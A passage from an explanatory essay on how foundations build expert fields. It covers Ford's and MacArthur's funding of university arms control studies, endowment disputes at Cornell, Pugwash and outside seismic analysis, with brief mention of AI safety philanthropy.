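# Philanthropic field-building in nuclear security, climate and AI

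## What does it mean for a foundation to build a field?

Field-building is grantmaking meant to create a lasting body of experts, institutions and shared knowledge. A foundation worried about a treaty can commission a report on it, but it builds a field when it endows a university centre to study treaties for decades and pays to train the students who will staff it. Since the Second World War, American foundations have used such grants to fund much of the expertise outside government on nuclear weapons and, later, on climate policy.

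Definitions of a field vary a little. *Field Building for Population-Level Change* (Farnham, Nothmann et al., 2020) defines it as the people and organisations working on one social problem, often with a shared body of knowledge. The study, done for the consultancy Bridgespan, covers more than 35 fields, from seatbelt use to marriage equality, but excludes academic disciplines. That exclusion fits nuclear weapons and AI badly, since university researchers make up much of both fields. An earlier Bridgespan guide, the James Irvine Foundation's *The Strong Field Framework* (2009), lists the features of a strong field: a shared identity, standards of practice, a knowledge base, leaders with grassroots support, and organised funding under a favourable policy. Some fields lack one of these. Conflict resolution, for example, never had a mass following, but the Hewlett Foundation supported it for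 two decades and made its last grants there in 2004.

### Three fields

Physicists and strategists outside government had argued about nuclear weapons since 1945, but the academic field, with its own centres, dates largely from grants that the Ford Foundation began making to universities in 1973. The MacArthur Foundation began funding the field in the mid-1980s, became its largest funder, and announced in 2021 that it would stop. *Foundations In Security*, Pasic's late-1990s survey of the main funders, divides their methods into two kinds, funding research and education, and funding policy development and the running of non-governmental organisations. It also cites a finding by Mary Lord, an analyst of grantmaking, that funding for peace and security fell after the Cold War while total foundation giving rose.

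Large-scale climate philanthropy is more recent. In 2008 a group of foundations created ClimateWorks to direct large sums according to a central plan. Two years later the US Senate abandoned a cap-and-trade bill that many foundation grantees had worked to pass. Cap and trade sets a legal limit on total emissions and lets companies buy and sell permits to emit.

AI safety is research and policy work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. AI governance covers the laws, institutions and company rules that direct how people build and use AI, and the study of them. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest funder of AI safety and has made grants on AI risk since 2015. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

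### The instruments and how long they take

An endowed centre is the most durable thing a foundation can buy, because the university invests the gift and uses the returns to pay professors and doctoral students whether or not the donor stays interested. A large grant can start several centres at once. Hewlett split $45 million equally among three universities for work on cyber security policy, according to Campus Technology's *Hewlett Grants $45 Million to Berkeley, MIT, Stanford for Cyber Security Policy* (2014). A new centre can grow quickly. Luke Muehlhauser's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017) recounts that the Kennedy Foundation paid for the Kennedy Institute of Ethics at Georgetown University in 1971, and that within three years the institute had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. The institute took longer to become influential, through work such as the Belmont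 Report, a founding text of research ethics published in 1978, whose main author was one of its early hires.

Fellowships pay for the first year or two of a career. One programme that Muehlhauser describes paid for economics students to take law degrees, and 16 of its 33 fellows went on to academic posts, mostly in law schools. A funder can see within about five years whether fellows have stayed in the subject, but it may take twenty to see whether any of them reach a post where they make decisions.

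Core support is money a grantee may spend as it sees fit, rather than money tied to one project. It lets a director keep good staff between projects and move them to a new problem as soon as it appears. It is hard to say when core support produces results, because the grantee did not promise specific ones. In regranting, a foundation gives money to an intermediary that chooses the final recipients. The foundation can fund many small, speculative grants without hiring staff to choose them, and the first grants can go out within months. It also gives up some control, and the intermediary can become a gatekeeper. *Evaluating Field-Level Progress Toward Systems Change* (Nothmann, Farnham and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators raised that worry about Liberation Ventures, which raises money for the American reparations movement.

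Convenings (workshops, conferences, standing committees) cost little and help people in a field get to know each other. Their effects can take decades to appear. In 1938, 26 scholars met to discuss a book by the journalist Walter Lippmann and coined the word "neoliberalism". Governments that shared their outlook took office in Britain and the United States around 1980.

A new institution gives a field a base that no university department can close, but it needs long-term funding. Heads of peacebuilding institutes who met in 2004 agreed that a new institute needs at least three years of start-up funding, with a horizon of about ten years, according to Eastern Mennonite University's *Institute leaders conferred in 2004* (2015). The sums can be small. The West Africa Network for Peacebuilding started in 1998 with $90,000 from the Winston Foundation and opened its own annual training institute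 four years later. Farnham and colleagues say a whole field needs funding for a decade or more.

### What the law allows

American tax law limits all of these instruments. Charities, which fall under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, may do only a limited amount of lobbying, which means trying to influence legislation. "Social welfare" groups, which fall under section 501(c)(4), may lobby without limit. Private foundations are 501(c)(3) organisations funded by a few sources, and Congress treats them more strictly than other charities. Under a 1969 act, a foundation that pays for lobbying owes a tax of 20 per cent of the sum, and a further 100 per cent if it fails to correct the matter in time (Chung, 2025, *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*). A foundation therefore may not earmark a grant for lobbying, in writing or by a spoken understanding, but it may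 fund public charities that lobby. It may give core support without such an earmark even if the charity later spends the money on lobbying, under the IRS's *General support grants to public charities*. A project grant may not exceed the part of the project's budget that does not go to lobbying. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Propaganda influencing legislation* (2012) gives the example of a charity planning a $200,000 project that includes $20,000 of lobbying. A foundation may give up to $180,000, and if it gives the full $200,000, $20,000 of it is a taxable expenditure.

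The rules still permit a good deal of policy work. Research may argue for a position if it presents the facts fully enough for readers to judge for themselves. Talking to executive officials about something other than legislation does not count as lobbying, which matters in arms control, where the executive does most of the negotiating. A foundation may also fund a 501(c)(4) group for charitable work other than lobbying or voter registration, if it first looks into the group's record, signs a written agreement and collects reports on the spending. Alliance for Justice's *Can a Private Foundation Make a Grant to a Non-Public Charity?* (2024) explains these duties, which are called "expenditure responsibility". Still, the rules give foundations a legal reason, in addition to any strategic one, to prefer research, training and core support to campaigns for a bill.

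### Four levels of effect

A foundation can look for the effects of field-building at four levels: outputs, field capacity, contribution to a policy decision, and change in the danger itself. The Heising-Simons Foundation's attempt to build a field of early mathematics education shows all four unusually clearly, though it has nothing to do with catastrophe. Between 2011 and 2023 the foundation made 194 grants to 84 organisations, worth about $107 million, and then hired evaluators. The table draws on Nothmann and colleagues' account of the evaluation.

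| Level | What one looks for | Early mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Papers, fellows, meetings | Research articles in leading early-childhood journals rose from 50 in the five years before 2012 to 304 in 2018–2022 |
| Field capacity | People and institutions that last | A research network with members from 12 universities; the evaluators still classed the field as "emerging" |
| Contribution to a policy decision | A law, rule or budget that the field helped to shape | 59 per cent of grantees surveyed agreed that early maths was a higher policy priority than a decade earlier |
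| Change in the danger itself | The problem shrinks | Fourth-grade maths scores stayed largely flat or fell |

The evidence gets weaker from articles to policy to test scores. Articles can be counted, but the count does not show how much of the rise the grants caused. The policy figure is an opinion from people whose income comes partly from the foundation. Flat test scores do not prove that the programme failed, and rising scores would not have proved much either, because a pandemic intervened and $107 million over twelve years is tiny compared with what the country spends on schools.

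Evidence of a grant's effects gets weaker with each step away from the grant, for several reasons. Each step brings in more people and events that could have produced the same result. Each step also takes time, and few evaluators have a baseline to start from, so grantees asked in 2023 what their field was like in 2011 have to rely on memory. Policy decisions are rare and unlike one another, so evaluators can't average across them. Some of the dangers also can't be measured. Emissions are counted in tonnes per year, but there is no data series for a nuclear war that did not happen or an AI catastrophe that was averted.

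Evaluators have responded by asking whether a grant was among the causes of a result (contribution) and giving up on measuring how much of the result was due to the funder (attribution). That is honest, but it can make the findings rather vague. The firm that evaluated Hewlett's programme on cyber policy concluded, in the Hewlett Foundation's words, that the foundation had "played a role" in building a more robust field. According to the Hewlett Foundation's *Cyber Initiative Summative Evaluation Executive Summary* (2024), the evaluators used internal documents, earlier studies, survey data, and interviews with the foundation's staff, grantees, consultants and fellow funders, nearly all of whom had some stake in the answer.

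### The counterfactual

A funder's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the grant. The latter, called the counterfactual, can't be observed.

Suppose a foundation pays for a young physicist's two-year fellowship in arms control. Fifteen years later, she is a senior official and writes an inspection clause into a treaty, and the foundation features her in its annual report. But she may already have been set on arms control and would have found another funder, or another official in her post might have written much the same clause. To estimate the fellowship's effect, the foundation could compare its fellows with the applicants it narrowly rejected. If 6 of its 20 fellows later held office, and so did 4 of the 20 runners-up, the fellowship would explain perhaps two careers in government, though the annual report would count six. In groups this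 small, even that difference could be chance. The comparison also wouldn't show whether the treaty would have included a similar clause without the fellowship.

The same difficulty applies to the best-known success story in the literature. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids began in 1995, and Farnham and colleagues note that youth smoking in the United States was falling steadily by 1997, from 36 per cent that year to 8 per cent in 2018. Bridgespan's *Field Building on Multiple Timescales* credits the campaign with having "contributed" to the fall. It very likely did, but in 1998 the tobacco companies also signed a very large legal settlement with the states, and cigarettes became much more expensive. The timing alone cannot show how much of the fall was due to the campaign, which may also have helped bring about some of these other changes.

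### What earlier fields suggest about the role of money

Muehlhauser wrote his study for Open Philanthropy and chose cases partly because they resembled research on AI risk as it stood in 2016. His main finding is that funders have tried most of the obvious methods, such as workshops, fellowships, professorships and centres, and that these often work. However, he drew candidates partly from collections of philanthropic success stories, so it is hard to say how many similar efforts failed. He also says he looked at most cases quickly, apart from bioethics.

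Bioethics seems to be the field where a small amount of philanthropic money had the most effect. Muehlhauser estimates that funders spent $10–20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s and probably played a major part in moving authority over medical ethics from doctors to a new profession. In 1972 none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics; by 1984, 84 per cent of schools did. Yet the historian Robert Baker, whom Muehlhauser quotes at length, attributes the shift to the American Medical Association, which had declined for decades to make authoritative statements on ethics. When scandals and heart transplants forced courts and commissions to address ethical questions, they turned to whoever had been working on them. In Europe, where medical societies had kept control of the subject, bioethicists remained second-tier authorities.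 The contrast suggests that the grants mattered because the American Medical Association had left that role open.

The size of a foundation's budget is a poor predictor of its effect on a field. The John A. Hartford Foundation had spent $451 million on geriatrics by 2012, many times the bioethics figure even after adjusting for inflation. Muehlhauser has little doubt that American geriatrics would have grown much more slowly without the foundation, but he finds it hard to judge how efficient the spending was. Environmentalism grew mostly on small donations. Foundations gave seed money to almost every new environmental group of the 1960s and early 1970s, but no grant programme explains why the share of Americans who wanted more government attention to pollution rose from 17 to 53 per cent between 1965 and 1970. One of the movement's most useful laws, the National Environmental Policy Act of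 1969, came from a senator who had essentially no help from the major environmental organisations.

The neoliberal movement had patient funders and planned decades ahead. Its likely donors also stood to get richer if its ideas were adopted, and Muehlhauser doubts that its methods would work for a cause without that advantage. Arms control and climate policy lack this advantage, and AI safety mostly does too.

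Philanthropists sustained cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of later revival) and molecular nanotechnology (machines that would build things atom by atom) for decades, but both fields stayed small. One possible reason is that cryobiologists and chemists shut them out, after advocates courted the general public before doing much technical work and spoke dismissively of those scientists. Muehlhauser allows, though, that doubtful science may be the whole explanation.

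Funders of the conservative legal movement visibly changed their minds about what to support. In 1980 Michael Horowitz wrote a report for the Scaife Foundation that attacked nearly everything conservative donors were then funding in the law, including regional law firms tied to local business. Over the next decade or so, the donors moved their money, much of it to the Federalist Society, a network of conservative law students and lawyers, and to a second generation of firms that won cases at the Supreme Court. Steven Teles, the movement's historian, observes that these patrons backed people they trusted and accepted vague, distant goals instead of relying on narrow measurement. That approach may well suit a field whose results take thirty years to appear, but it makes it hard for outsiders to tell good judgement from luck.

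Besides Muehlhauser's survey, Open Philanthropy paid for two studies by the historian Paul Rubinson. One covers the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met, and the other covers philanthropy's part in slowing the spread of nuclear weapons.

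## How did the Ford Foundation create university arms control studies?

American foundations paid for university experts on the Soviet Union well before they paid for experts on nuclear weapons. After the Second World War the Rockefeller and Carnegie foundations set up centres of Russian studies at Columbia and Harvard. The Ford Foundation began by funding individuals. According to the Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of donors, Ford spent $35 million over two and a half decades on fellowships for students and established scholars of foreign regions, and started funding institutions once there were specialists to staff them. It gave $15 million in grants for "area studies" from 1960, and in 1961 set aside another $21 million for programmes at Indiana, Michigan, Princeton and other universities.

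Foundation money could even move a centre from one university to another. In 1951 Yale's president objected that the work of its Center of International Studies was too close to policy. The centre moved to Princeton with Rockefeller support, and many of the Yale professors went with it.

No university centres of this kind studied nuclear weapons. Most of the people who understood the weapons had learned about them in government service: physicists from the Manhattan Project, presidential science advisers, and analysts at the RAND Corporation, which began in 1946 as a project of the Army Air Forces. Professors who wanted to stay involved consulted for the weapons laboratories or spent their summers advising the Pentagon.

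### Ten years of meetings

Ford's first grants for arms control paid mainly for discussion. The foundation helped launch the Institute for Strategic Studies in London in 1958, and in the early 1960s it funded a study group of Harvard and MIT faculty. In June 1963 its international affairs staff were writing to scientists to compile an inventory of research, apparently on arms control, and ask where more was needed. Meselson (1963), a Harvard molecular biologist who was due to spend two months at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, replied that he did not yet know the field well enough to have an opinion.

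That year Ford also began to fund a committee at the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, which its members called the Soviet-American Disarmament Study. Its chairman was Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist who had attended the first Pugwash conference in 1957 and had served on a disarmament committee for President Eisenhower. The Academy's guide to the committee's papers, *RG XXI-B*, gives its history. The committee first brought Americans and Soviets together in June 1964, for two weeks of informal, off-the-record talks in Cambridge, Massachusetts, about the spread of nuclear weapons and defences against missiles. For a few years in the late 1960s it left Soviet-American talks to Pugwash and worked on Indian and Japanese security instead. It resumed the talks in 1969 and held the last one in Moscow in August 1975, after which the Ford grant expired.

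Many of the people in the committee's files later had roles in university arms control programmes. Franklin Long, a Cornell chemist who travelled to Moscow with Doty in 1965, later ran Cornell's programme. George Rathjens of MIT, who reported to the committee on trips to Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union, later advised Harvard's. When Ford decided in 1973 to fund a field of arms control studies, it had known several of the likely leaders for about ten years.

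### Money without applications

McGeorge Bundy became president of the Ford Foundation in 1966. He had been dean of Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences and then national security adviser to President Kennedy. In the White House, he had opposed the physicist Leo Szilard's proposal for informal contacts between American and Soviet scientists. But by the early 1970s, he and Doty both worried that the arms control experts of the wartime generation would soon be gone and that nobody was training their successors.

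Steven Miller, who joined Doty's programme in the 1970s and later directed its work on international security, pieced together the programme's origins from documents and colleagues' memories. According to local legend, Doty and Bundy invented the university centres over a pitcher of martinis at a summer meeting in Aspen, Colorado, and sketched them on a napkin. Miller thinks this is a good story that might even be true.

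Bundy convened a panel of consultants, and based on its report, Ford's board appropriated $4.5 million in March 1973 for research and teaching on international security and arms control. Ford staff also prepared a 20-page paper for that board meeting, *Europe and the United States in a changing world* (1973), which covered arms control among other subjects. According to the foundation's annual report for that year, the first recipients were Harvard, Cornell, MIT and the Graduate Institute of International Studies in Geneva. Harvard got $3 million and Cornell got $400,000 over five years. If both sums came out of the March appropriation, about $1.1 million remained for all other recipients.

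Two details are uncertain. The $3 million is Miller's figure, but The Harvard Crimson's *A $4 Million Vote of Confidence* described Ford's support for the programme since 1973 as "smaller annual grants". Both may be right if Ford paid in instalments. Carl Kaysen, an economist and former government adviser who wrote an obituary of Bundy, remembered Stanford as an early recipient, though the annual report does not list it. Stanford University's *Third Interim Report to the Ford Foundation* covers the twelve months from March 1976, so Stanford's grant probably began in 1974.

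Bundy made the programme a personal priority and bypassed the foundation's usual procedures. Ford picked a few universities that it thought could lead the field, without holding a competition, and offered them large sums over several years. This spared the professors most of the work of writing proposals and saved a great deal of time. The board voted in March, and in the academic year that began that autumn Harvard was supporting eleven graduate and postdoctoral fellows. A year later it had 21 research fellows and a directing staff of four. By 1978, more than 50 fellows and graduate students had spent time there, according to the Belfer Center's *BCSIA Annual Report, 1977-1978* (the Harvard programme took the Belfer name much later).

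The drawback was that Ford took its advice from a very small circle. The Belfer Center lists Long from Cornell and three MIT professors on Harvard's advisory committee in 1977–78, so people at two of the other Ford programmes helped guide Harvard's. It also lists Albert Carnesale and Michael Nacht, both on Harvard's directing staff, as consultants to Ford that year. Nacht advised the foundation on international security and arms control, the subject of the grants that supported his own programme.

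The people best placed to notice that the programme was going wrong had good reasons not to tell Ford. The arrangement also exposed Ford to the charge that it favoured establishment views. There is no sign that anyone behaved improperly, and a funder in so small a field would have struggled to find knowledgeable advisers with no stake in it.

Skipping the competition also made the grants harder to evaluate. Ford left no list of narrowly rejected universities to compare with those it funded, so it is hard to know how much arms control research would have happened anyway. Some certainly would have, since Long founded Cornell's programme in 1970, three years before the first large Ford grant, and Harvard and MIT professors had been meeting on the subject for a decade. It seems less likely that any of these universities would have paid for twenty full-time fellows itself.

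### What the first grants produced

The Stanford report is unusually direct evidence of what a grantee told the foundation. In its introduction, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg argued that the numerical limits in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between Washington and Moscow had at best sped up qualitative improvements in weapons, and at worst set a minimum as well as a maximum size for the two arsenals. He thought the better case for the talks might be what each side learned about the other's fears. Critics replied that Soviet doctrine really aimed at being able to fight a nuclear war, and Lederberg admitted that researchers had "very limited analytical tools, if any" for assessing such claims. He wanted more study of weapons that could attack satellites, because each side relied on satellites to check that the other was keeping its agreements.

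Lederberg took some of his argument from an article by the theorist Hedley Bull in *International Security*, a quarterly that Doty's programme at Harvard had recently started. This is a small piece of evidence that the grants were building a field, since a Ford grantee in California was drawing on an article that another Ford grantee had published in Massachusetts. The journal had printed roughly 200 articles by the end of the Harvard centre's ninth year, by the Belfer Center's own count, and the research staff had produced several hundred other publications. These totals don't show whether governments were any better advised.

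### From grants to endowments

Ford's first grants ran for a fixed term, but in 1977 it offered Harvard $4 million to turn Doty's programme into a permanent Center for Science and International Affairs at the Kennedy School of Government, the Harvard Crimson reported. Ira Jackson, the school's associate dean, said the centre would no longer have to do "job shop" studies for the government or rely on "soft" money from outside each year. Beyond the income, this independence from government contracts mattered because the centre's scholars studied the government's own weapons policy.

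The $4 million endowment would have provided about $200,000 a year, since universities commonly spend about 5 per cent of an endowment annually. If Ford's earlier $3 million had covered five years, the programme had been receiving $600,000 a year, three times as much. The gift guaranteed that the centre would survive but could not keep it at its old size. According to the Belfer Center, Harvard added money raised for a wider programme in public policy, and The Harvard Crimson reported in 1982 that Ford was still contributing. This mix of sources was useful at a time when, according to the newspaper, fewer people were moving between the centre and Washington than under earlier presidents.

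### The promise that Cornell did not keep

Cornell's Peace Studies Program was smaller, and was the only programme Ford backed in 1973 with "peace" in its name. In its first project, physicists and political scientists who opposed the Vietnam War studied the American bombing of Indochina, including the long-term environmental damage. Ford's grant of $400,000, or $80,000 a year, paid for research and a weekly seminar that still meets.

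In December 1978 Ford wrote to Cornell offering $500,000 for a fund to which the university would add $250,000. The fund would support the programme for ten years and then serve as its permanent endowment. Cornell would also have to pay the programme $30,000 a year on top of the fund's income, and to increase that sum over time. Ford described the increase as a response to inflation but tied it to the growth of the university's operating budget, probably because it did not want to hold Cornell to the inflation rate if the budget failed to keep up with prices.

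At 5 per cent, a fund of $750,000 yields $37,500 a year. The university's extra $30,000 would have brought the programme's income to $67,500, somewhat less than under the first grant. Without that payment, the programme would have had less than half its previous income, in a decade of high inflation.

Cornell's president, Frank Rhodes, accepted the terms and also promised Bundy that the university would seek additional endowment. It did not seek the endowment, and it never paid the annual supplement. A few years later Judith Reppy, a scholar in the programme, came across the commitment. Her discovery prompted a Cornell vice president, Robert Barker, to warn a colleague in October 1983 that the university might be "delinquent" on its promise to seek more endowment. His memo had no effect. Members of the programme kept raising the matter, as late as 2016, but the administration never acknowledged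 the debt. The university's centre for international studies did provide office space and some administrative help, though less of both over time.

This version of events comes from the programme's side of the dispute, but it is based on letters and memos by Ford and Cornell officials. The sums are large for a small programme. Adjusted only for inflation, $30,000 in 1978 was worth nearly $150,000 in 2025. Annual payments of that value from 1979 to 2025 would have totalled about $7 million in 2025 dollars, almost twice the value of the original endowment. University budgets grew faster than prices, so a calculation based on Cornell's budget would give an even larger figure.

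No one at Ford made Cornell pay. Bundy left the foundation in 1979, soon after the agreement. The staff who remembered its terms moved on, and the foundation's interests changed. Ford could perhaps have demanded its $500,000 back, but someone would have had to check whether Cornell was paying and be willing to quarrel with a university over a programme the foundation no longer cared much about. Funders usually influence grantees through the prospect of another grant, but an endowment is meant to make further grants unnecessary. Bundy's way of working probably weakened enforcement further, since a programme that depended on the president's personal interest was likely to lose its protector when he left.

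Ford could have avoided relying on a promise by putting in more capital. Producing $30,000 a year at 5 per cent takes $600,000, which is more than Ford originally gave Cornell. The promise let Ford secure a permanent programme for less than half the price. This largely worked, and the programme still exists as the Judith Reppy Institute for Peace and Conflict Studies.

### Harvard finds another donor

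Harvard's centre fared much better. After a gift from Robert and Renée Belfer, it was "reendowed, refurbished, and renamed" in 1996–97, in the words of the Belfer Center's *BCSIA Annual Report, 1996-1997*. By then well over 100 people worked there or had close ties to it.

It was also no longer mainly an arms control centre. Doty had founded it to revive serious analysis of nuclear dangers, but in 1990 it took on programmes in environmental policy and in science and technology policy, and by 1997 international security was one of four research programmes. Ford's endowment had secured an institution that was free to pursue new subjects and new funding. That may be why it thrived, since a centre devoted only to Soviet-American arms control would have had trouble attracting a donor six years after the Soviet Union collapsed.

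Ford gave Harvard eight times as much endowment as Cornell, which explains part of the difference between them. Harvard's administrators also had their own reasons for wanting the centre. The Kennedy School was new and planned to open at least six research centres, and Graham Allison, its incoming dean in 1977, thought Ford's gift mattered most for the push it would give the others. Twenty years later, Allison was directing the centre when the Belfers re-endowed it. Cornell's programme had no comparable patron in the administration. It was also better known for critics of the arms race than for future officials like those who passed through Harvard, which may have mattered to rich donors. Two cases are too few to tell which factor mattered most, but a funder choosing where to put an endowment might do well to ask what the university would do with the centre if the money came with no conditions.

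### Ford turns to other causes

As philanthropic funding for security shrank after the Cold War, Ford moved towards social justice and education in the United States, causes that Bundy had also cared about as the foundation's president.

Ford kept some of its work in foreign affairs. The Ford Foundation's *1993 Annual Report* still has a chapter on international affairs, and Pasic profiled Ford among the foundations with an interest in security later in the decade. But Pasic also describes foundations broadening the term "security" to cover the environment, human rights and economic development, and finds it hard to judge whether grants for these subjects made up for the fall in traditional ones. They mostly did not for specialists in missile defence or treaty inspection, because a foundation could keep funding security in this broader sense while paying for fewer and fewer people who knew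 how the weapons worked.

American public money did not fill the gap. Peace research institutes founded in the 1960s in Oslo, Stockholm and Frankfurt kept working after the Cold War, but neither the US federal government nor the states supported anything like them. The United States Institute of Peace, which Congress founded in 1984, did little for universities in its early years beyond paying for doctoral fellowships. American programmes without a large endowment had to seek money from the remaining foundations, above all MacArthur.

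## How did MacArthur widen the field and bring in scientists?

The MacArthur Foundation of Chicago set up a programme on peace and security in 1984, eleven years after Ford's first large grants to universities. Jerome Wiesner, a board member who had been science adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, pushed for it. About 70,000 nuclear weapons existed at the time, and President Reagan was talking about building more. Kennette Benedict, who directed the programme from 1991 to 2005, recalled its beginnings in a conversation the foundation published, *Reflecting on the Origins and Successes of Our Nuclear Grantmaking* (Benedict, Platz and Schlater, 2024). She said that many young people had turned away from international security after the Vietnam War and that policy centred on deterrence (preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate). Wiesner wanted to fund graduate students and postdoctoral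 fellows because he expected them to ask "rude questions".

Bundy, at Ford, had wanted to find successors to the wartime generation of arms control experts. Wiesner also wanted those successors to argue with that generation, and finding such people required a different way of giving money.

### Small grants to many people

Wiesner recruited Ruth Adams as the first director. She had twice edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine founded by Manhattan Project veterans. In the programme's first year, she, the board and an advisory panel discussed whether to fund only work on nuclear weapons or also work on the causes of war. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World*, they kept the remit loosely defined in the hope that people from other disciplines would bring better ideas.

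In seven years Adams helped award $133 million to 655 recipients, or about $200,000 each. The average of $19 million a year was more than Ford's entire 1973 appropriation, even after adjusting for inflation. Recipients included Harvard, Cornell and Daniel Ellsberg, the former RAND analyst who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War. Adams also encouraged work in anthropology, sociology and literature, subjects with little history of studying security. An anthropologist might ask, for example, how people at a weapons laboratory come to think of their work as ordinary.

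MacArthur funded individuals through grants to major universities for fellowships, Social Science Research Council fellowships for scholars elsewhere, and research-and-writing grants for journalists, activists and independent analysts. George Lopez, who helped create a peace studies institute at the University of Notre Dame and later received a MacArthur grant, credits the foundation with looking beyond "the same academic stars". He remembers that the recipients included leaders of the Nuclear Freeze movement, which campaigned for both superpowers to stop building nuclear weapons.

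Ford had picked a handful of universities and let their directors choose the people. Adams and her colleagues had to find more than ninety recipients in an average year. This was a lot of work, but one poor choice did MacArthur little harm, and a writer whom a Harvard committee would not have hired could still get paid to write a book. MacArthur also depended less on a few professors who sat on one another's committees. But research-and-writing grants created no permanent jobs. A journalist who finished a book on missiles could move on to health care, and no institution had to replace her.

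MacArthur funded university programmes for several years at a time, after which the grants came up for renewal. This gave the foundation leverage over its grantees that Ford had lacked at Cornell, but it also meant that a programme could lose its funding when the foundation's interests changed.

The evidence that the small grants worked comes mostly from recipients' later careers. The foundation cites, for example, Bonnie Jenkins, who did research at Harvard with MacArthur support and later became the State Department's under secretary for arms control. The foundation doesn't compare its grantees with the people it turned down.

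### The university programmes after the Cold War

The main university recipients included Harvard, Stanford, Cornell and Princeton, along with a consortium of Minnesota, Wisconsin and Stanford that trained graduate students. Benedict remembers Stanford's centre as "a tiny little program" when MacArthur began to support it. She also says that MacArthur gave Harvard's centre "some of the first funding" in 1984, which can't be right, because Ford had funded it eleven years earlier. Her recollections are a good guide to what MacArthur's staff were trying to do, but are less reliable on which funder made an institution grow.

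When the Cold War ended, MacArthur stayed in the field but broadened its subject. By the late 1990s it had merged six programme areas into two, one of them called Global Security and Sustainability, as Pasic noted at the time. The foundation kept making research-and-writing grants until 2005, on subjects that now included migration and refugees.

The university programmes fared differently. Minnesota's was based in a centre for the study of global change and kept its support for some time. When it won a new three-year grant of $992,000, Benedict told the Minnesota Daily that the university had taken the lead in opening up new areas of research. Harvard kept its nuclear specialists, and MacArthur gave more than $20 million between 1987 and 2021 to Managing the Atom, Harvard's project on nuclear materials and weapons.

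Cornell's Peace Studies Program had relied on MacArthur for graduate fellowships, workshops and the occasional postdoctoral visitor. The foundation funded some of the programme's work on ethnic conflict, then ended its institutional support. Ford's endowment kept the programme going, but its expertise on weapons declined. "We haven't got a single PhD candidate studying nuclear weapons," Judith Reppy of the programme said in Physics Today's *MacArthur Pumps Funds Into Science Policy Positions* (2003). Reppy was about to receive a grant to fix this shortage and so had some reason to stress it, but she gave a specific count, which is harder to exaggerate than a general impression.

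### Cyrus Eaton's conference

Private money funded scientists' work on arms control long before MacArthur existed. In July 1957 Cyrus Eaton, a Cleveland industrialist, paid for 22 scientists from ten countries to meet at his house in Pugwash, the Nova Scotia village where he was born. Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein had called for such a meeting two years earlier, in a manifesto on the danger of hydrogen bombs. Ruth Adams was the only woman and the only non-scientist there. Later conferences kept the name Pugwash.

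It is difficult to say what Eaton's money achieved. When asked in 1995 for cases in which Pugwash had influenced policy, Adams replied, in *Reflections 1957-2003*, that this was the wrong question and that the conferences had kept alive "a spirit of international community". Peace Magazine's *The impact of Pugwash* argues, more critically, that Pugwash always tried to work through official negotiators, which made sense at first because probably nobody would have listened to the scientists otherwise. But arms control then became a culture of its own, focused on numbers and limits, and disappointed people who had hoped for disarmament.

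The talks seem to have changed some minds, at least on missile defence. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who knew many of the participants, describes the argument in Columbia University's *Frank von Hippel Oral History*. In the Soviet-American study group that Paul Doty led and Ford funded, the Soviet scientists began by saying that defence was good and offence was bad. The Americans replied that an attacker could easily neutralise a defence or, failing that, overwhelm it with more warheads. A country that built interceptors would therefore end up facing more weapons. This is roughly what happened to the Soviet Union, which deployed 64 interceptors around Moscow while the United States put thousands of extra warheads on its missiles.

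The Soviet scientists slowly changed their minds, and in 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited interceptors to an insignificant number. The scientists deserve only part of the credit, because officials had made the same case. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, made it to the Soviet premier in 1967.

### What physicists outside government could add

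In March 1983 President Reagan proposed a defence against nuclear missiles, and critics called the plan "Star Wars". A group of Soviet scientists led by Evgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist, wrote an open letter asking whether their Western colleagues had changed their minds about such systems. Von Hippel, who then chaired the Federation of American Scientists, wrote back that his organisation had not. He and a few colleagues went to Moscow that year, and the two groups kept meeting.

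The US government employed far more physicists than any university programme, and they had access to secret data, but it lacked people who could contradict it in public. Physicists at weapons laboratories need permission to publish, and those who consult for the Pentagon may be reluctant to criticise a client. Von Hippel said in 2003 that many physicists advised the government on these problems but few taught them or did unclassified research on them at their universities. Those few could publish their calculations for members of Congress, reporters and Soviet scientists to check.

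Physicists at Cornell, whose programme MacArthur supported, argued that Reagan's missile defence system was technically infeasible but would still be destabilising, because the other side would have to plan for it. With colleagues at the University of Illinois, they also organised a boycott, and by 1987 more than half of the physicists in the country's top 20 departments had pledged not to work on the project. The boycott showed how widely physicists shared these doubts, but it also helped supporters of missile defence dismiss the analysis as politics.

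A dispute about Soviet nuclear tests shows the value of outside analysis more clearly. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. Seismologists answered that the administration had misread the signals. They estimate an explosion's yield from the magnitude of its seismic waves, which rises by roughly three-quarters of a unit for every tenfold increase in yield. The waves travelled better through the hard rock around the Soviet test site than through the rock in Nevada, where the Americans had worked out their scale. If the harder rock added 0.3 to the magnitude, an analyst using the Nevada scale would overestimate the yield by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5, and would mistake a legal 100-kiloton test for an illegal 250-kiloton one. Once the seismologists corrected for the rock, the Soviet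 Union seemed to be complying with the treaty.

Everyone in this argument agreed that seismic estimates were uncertain. Van der Vink and Paine, who wrote a history of the treaty negotiations, accuse opponents of a test ban of misrepresenting this uncertainty and treating it as a fatal flaw in the method. A similar case came up after the Cold War, in August 1997, when the US government accused Russia of a secret nuclear test in the Arctic. Seismologists outside government showed that the signals came from an undersea earthquake, and the government withdrew the charge, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Rethinking Global Security* (2004). Von Hippel thought that without these seismologists, pressure would have grown on the United States to resume its own tests.

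### Princeton's programme

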